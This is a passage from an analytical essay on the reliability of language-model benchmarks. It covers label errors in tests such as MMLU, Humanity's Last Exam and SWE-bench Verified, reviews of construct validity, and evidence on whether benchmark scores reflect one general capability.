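Gema and colleagues also argue that the errors are serious enough to change how models rank. They report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology once they removed the flawed questions. But it was 16th on a public leaderboard of at least 56 models and first in a group of ten. Within that group, it rose from eighth to first.

Its rise from eighth to joint first doesn't mean much either. Only 43 virology questions were sound, and the top models answered 40 of them correctly while the bottom model answered 37. Even if a top model and the bottom model differed on only three questions, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided a quarter of the time.

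Scores changed most in human sexuality, where GPT-4's fell from 0.91 to 0.43. Removing flawed questions cannot explain this fall. Even if GPT-4 had matched the official answer on every flawed question, at least 84% of the questions would have to be flawed, and the paper's appendix lists 17 out of 100 as flawed. In the same subject, the score of a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 0.37 to 0.94, which would require at least 61% to be flawed.

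The scores before and after probably come from different runs or grading methods. Gema and colleagues say they took the models' answers from a leaderboard version released on May 15, 2024, but one of the ten models is dated June 20. My guess is that a safety filter that blocked answers about sex in one of the runs could have had this effect. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now out of date.

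Label errors can still make models harder to compare by adding noise. If two models guess independently on flawed questions with four options, exactly one will match the official answer 37.5% of the time. With 6.49% of questions flawed, this adds about 2.4 percentage points to d, the share of items on which exactly one model is marked right. For two strong models that differ on only 1% of the sound questions, this more than triples both d and the number of items needed to tell them apart. The real effect is probably smaller, because capable models often choose the same answer to a flawed question.

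### Audits of newer tests

More difficult tests are harder to check for errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields. Scale AI, a data company that helped build it, tested candidate questions on leading models such as GPT-4o and o1. Only questions the models did badly on, 13,000 in all, went on to human review, so this was also adversarial filtering.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and put the error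 rate at 18%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. They judged 668 questions sound as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The last two groups make up almost three-quarters of the test, but not all of their official answers were wrong. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation of the answer, which does not affect scoring, and many of the uncertain ones may be fine.

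The corrections raised the scores of the seven models in Zhai and colleagues' main comparison by about 8 to 12 points and changed their order only by breaking a tie. The gap between the first and third models shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the questions whose wording or official answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. In this case, the errors mostly made the models look less capable than they were and had little effect on the ranking. The size of the gain is less certain because the team used models' answers as evidence when repairing questions, which may have biased the new official answers towards those that models tend to give.

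Programming benchmarks have a similar problem, but their "official answer" is a set of automated tests that a model's code has to pass. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, was a repaired version of an earlier benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that it had audited 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

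That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly might score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and the apparent slowdown in progress may largely have been models approaching this ceiling. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks, so the company has some interest in blaming the tests, but independent programmers can check whether a test rejects working code.

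These audits support Bowman and Dahl's demand for reliable labels, but they also show that one round of corrections rarely fixes every error. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remained in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor whose makers had rechecked part of the original.

### Failures that remain after cleaning

Label errors make models look less able than they are. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that scores 95% on an old test has mastered it and the other 5% is noise. They cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks to produce "platinum benchmarks", which have so few errors and ambiguities that a model can score 100%.

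To save time, they gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand only the questions that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong official answers and removed badly written questions. This method misses a flawed question if every model gives the official answer, so their error counts are minimums. But they checked every remaining model failure, so they could be confident that those failures were genuine.

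The assumption was right for some benchmarks and wrong for others. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, flawed questions caused 77% of the models' apparent errors. They caused 48% on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, but only 5% on a set of high-school maths questions from MMLU. After cleaning, models still got about five of the 274 GSM8K questions wrong on average.

Some of these failures followed a pattern. In one problem, a school needs buses for 4,422 students, with six seats on each bus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 is 737, then wrote that the school couldn't use a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. When Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems like this, the model made the same mistake about 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Nobody would have noticed this pattern from a 95% score on a test with many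 flawed questions, because the real mistakes would have been mixed in with apparent mistakes caused by the questions themselves.

The models they tested were current in January 2025, so these mistakes are weak evidence about newer ones. The method is still useful because it made benchmarks that developers had begun to retire capable of revealing real failures again. This supports Bowman and Dahl's view that static tests are worth repairing.

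Removing ambiguous questions from a benchmark makes its labels more reliable, but the benchmark then covers less of what people need from a model. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 they sampled from a benchmark of questions about pictures. Many of those removed were presumably ambiguous, like one asking whether a baby was wearing socks when the picture didn't show its feet. People often ask ambiguous questions, and a good assistant has to notice when there is no clear answer.

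## Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark can be free of label errors and still not measure the ability in its name. *Measuring what Matters*, an Oxford-led study, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks to see how carefully benchmark makers deal with this problem. Its co-authors include Raji, who led the 2021 critique of "general" benchmarks.

### What the Oxford-led review found

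The team started with 46,114 articles published at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445.

For each article, the reviewers traced a chain from the phenomenon to the task, the metric (the scoring rule) and the claim. One benchmark in the review is meant to measure "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. Its task is to read fictional conversations and answer questions about what the speakers believe. A high score supports a claim about theory of mind only if the questions require that ability and the metric gives good answers high scores.

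Most articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but the team classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, means different things to different researchers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a plain-English request. Readily accessible datasets supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%, and 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.

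Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The review also reports that 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, but its appendix shows that most of these qualified because the benchmark itself was realistic. Only 23 articles, about 5%, compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, as Alaa, Raji and colleagues did with hospital notes.

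### The eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

The team makes eight recommendations and tries them out on GSM8K, the popular set of school maths problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The makers name both the problems (school maths) and the ability (informal reasoning). They could also measure reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | A model can reason well and slip on the arithmetic. The makers gave their own model a calculator, but the scoring could do the arithmetic for every model. |
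| Use representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts, and people checked the problems. Reworded versions would test a known weakness of language models. |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The makers wrote the problems from scratch. |
| Prepare for contamination | The makers could have held some problems back and added a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test in their training data. |
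| Use statistics to compare models | The test is large, and the makers report standard deviations over several runs. |
| Analyse the errors | The makers did not. Other researchers later sorted the errors into types, which helped improve models. |
| Justify validity | The makers compare GSM8K with other maths datasets but do not discuss how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general. |

The team concludes that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but that contamination has probably raised scores, since models do significantly worse on new problems of the same kind. It is less convinced that the score measures "logical reasoning".

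GSM8K also shows that a checklist can miss flawed questions. It does fairly well on item quality because people checked the problems before release, yet Vendrow and colleagues traced 48% of models' apparent errors on it to flawed questions.

### How far to trust the review

The review examines what articles report, not whether their scores mislead anyone. A team may write little about the validity of a good benchmark or defend a poor one at length.

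The coding is also uncertain. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much lower on some of the main questions. Reviewers agreed on whether an article defined its phenomenon only 54% of the time, for a kappa of 0.07. Kappa was 0.15 for how realistic the task was and 0.12 for how the makers chose their items. The reported share of contested definitions is 47.8%, but the appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make it 53%, so the evidence supports only "about half".

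Reviewers agreed far more often (93%) on whether an article's claims stayed within its own definition of the phenomenon. They judged that the claims stayed within it in 435 cases and went beyond it in 18. This weakens the case for blaming benchmark makers for hype. If people often exaggerate what scores show, most of the exaggeration may happen after publication, when developers and journalists quote the scores, or the makers' definitions may be too broad to begin with.

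Public summaries were harsher than the data. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) says that many tests "lack scientific rigour" and lists the 16% figure first among its findings. It warns that reported differences between models could be due to chance. Chance could explain small gaps on short tests, but not a 30-point gap on a thousand questions, even if nobody ran a significance test. Readers can often estimate the margin of error from the score and the number of items. The review also gives no agreement figure for its question about statistics.

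Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in an opinion piece, *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, that about half of the papers reviewed did not clearly define what they meant to measure. In the review itself, however, only about a fifth of the articles had no definition, and about half of the definitions were contested.

Finally, the review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish without peer review, as the team acknowledges. Some of these are among the most widely quoted, and the review can't show whether they are better or worse than the ones it covers.

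### Convergent and discriminant validity

Only 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with other benchmarks for similar phenomena. Campbell and Fiske made such comparisons central to validating a psychological test. Tests of the same phenomenon should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more with each other than with tests of different phenomena (discriminant validity).

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two maths benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores track scores on history trivia just as closely, nobody has shown that MATH measures anything specifically mathematical. It might measure a more general skill at benchmarks.

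Tests can also agree because they share a format. Two multiple-choice tests of unrelated subjects might rank models similarly because some models are better at multiple choice. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which adapts Campbell and Fiske's framework to 56 AI benchmarks, therefore lists as a third consideration whether tests of different concepts agree more than expected when they share a method.

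Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch AI's description of its method swaps the last two figures, but its summary says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them, which fits only this order.)

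These benchmarks therefore have good convergent validity but weak discriminant validity. Scores on a maths test correlate with scores on a coding test almost as strongly as with scores on another maths test. The figures are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. With so few, two unrelated benchmarks would have a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

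Defenders of benchmarks can cite the high correlations between scores on different benchmarks as evidence of general capability. If a score supported claims only about the tasks in the benchmark, as Raji and colleagues argue, a maths score should be a poor guide to how a model ranks at coding, but it is a good one. Critics can reply that benchmarks named after maths, coding and reasoning have not been shown to measure three different things. The correlations support the claim that one model is stronger than another overall, but do little to support the claim that it is stronger at reasoning in particular.

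### One dominant dimension

Researchers also study this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Each sum is called a component. When one component captures far more variation than the others and every benchmark has a positive weight in it, researchers call it a general factor.

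In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component of benchmark scores captures about half of the variation, and its largest weights are all positive. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced maths, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled in the missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the data look more one-dimensional than it is.

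Other teams also find a general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report one across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) attributes 79.4% of the variation on benchmarks of economically useful work to the first component. In tests of human intelligence, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, and psychologists still disagree about whether it reflects a single ability or many overlapping ones.

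Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component in AI benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities.

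Benchmark scores would look much the same in a deep world and a contingent one, but we should expect very different results on a task nobody has tested. A model that does well on benchmarks will probably do well on the new task in a deep world, whereas in a contingent world it will do well only if its developer has prepared it for something similar.

Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. A better test would be to check whether an unusual benchmark that is absent from the training data correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual.

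Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to such a test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to assess abstract reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility in people. Models' scores on these tests correlated positively with their scores on standard benchmarks, which slightly supports the deep explanation. But the team tested only ten models, and the original tests are famous enough for descriptions of them to be in the training data.

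Their results also show why the name of a test can mislead. One task is to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one image version and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A low score on the image version would be poor evidence of weak working memory, because much of the difficulty was in reading the picture.

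### Newer and larger models

The dominant component might reflect only the mix of models in the sample. Reading ability and shoe size are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Similarly, if a sample includes both GPT-2 from 2019 and a model from 2025, the newer model will score higher on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations for this reason.

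One remedy is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this with four benchmarks and found that the first component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. The fall coincided with the arrival of models that work through problems at length before answering, and would fit the contingent explanation. But the later group contains only four models, and with four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would give a first component of roughly 60%, so very little can be concluded from the 64%.

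Kearns, a co-author of the Oxford-led review, used far more data, with scores from 4,395 models on 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that a model's size predicted. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it. He measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so differences in training data could explain some of the rest.

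Kearns argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is a stand-in for model size. He treats each score as a combination of hidden abilities and measurement error. In the standard version of this approach, one factor accounts for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In his version, where size influences the hidden abilities, the two largest factors account for 41% and 36%, so neither dominates.

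But Kearns also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for slower progress near the top of a scale. When he rescaled the scores but left size out, the largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same split. Rescaling alone removed the dominant factor, so the result doesn't show that general capability is merely size. Kearns's model also predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than a rival method, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

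Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied over 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard, using their answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They preferred a statistical model in which each answer depends on a general factor, a factor specific to the benchmark, and noise. Larger models reliably score higher on the general factor. Scores on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions, don't rise reliably with size and seem to depend on how developers tune their models after the main training. This is some of the best evidence that a benchmark can measure something other than general capability.

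The evidence for the benchmark labels is weaker. When Hardy and colleagues randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, some of their more flexible models still fitted the data well, so the benchmark a question belongs to only partly explains which questions group together.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor alone. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there, but only one model in its top 1% did. They blame the drops on noise and quirks of the leaderboard. Some models may instead have dropped because they had a real strength on one benchmark, which a ranking by the general factor ignores. Either way, a place at the very top of such a leaderboard is weak evidence that a model is among the most capable overall.

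### Rankings after equal practice

Closely related benchmarks sometimes rank models differently, though they should rank them alike if they measure one general capability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) think the main reason is that some models were trained more on a particular kind of question. They compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on the same practice questions for each benchmark.

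When models were tested as released, two benchmarks on average put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time (a Kendall's tau of 0.52). After the models had equal practice, agreement rose to 88% (0.76). It improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and a single component then accounted for 86% of the variation.

For example, agreement between the two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, was 0.55 as released, lower than the average agreement between maths and commonsense reasoning tests (0.64). By Campbell and Fiske's standard, they failed as measures of a shared mathematical ability. After practice, their agreement rose to 0.84, higher than the agreement between maths and any other category. Most of the other categories were still not distinct. Science tests, for instance, agreed more with general question-answering tests (0.81) than with each other (0.77).

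These results support the critics on scores as developers usually report them, since those scores partly measure preparation for that kind of test. They support the defenders on what models could do with the same preparation, but this conclusion needs more caution because the sample runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and size alone could produce much of the agreement. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks where practice had odd effects, such as failing to help many of the models. The stable rankings that Hardt found on image datasets seem to extend to small language models, provided that all of them get the same practice first.

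Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, get a similar result without a separate set of practice questions. They give each model one solved example, then let it attempt the benchmark's own questions repeatedly and reward answers that match its most common answer. Afterwards, the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA were again much more alike.

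Wang and Heckel also compared a base model with versions specially trained in reasoning. In published results, the specially trained versions led by an average of 27 percentage points, but this lead almost vanished after practice. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the test. But the practice may have taught the base model to reason better instead of revealing an ability it already had, and equal scores afterwards are consistent with either explanation. At least one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, so special training produced some gains that this practice could not.

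Scoring rules can also make related benchmarks rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one component explains 95.25% of the variation in scores. Yet two benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a rank correlation (tau) of only 0.29. The two used incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. Even when one component explains most of the variation in scores, two tests of the same skill won't necessarily agree on which of two models is better.
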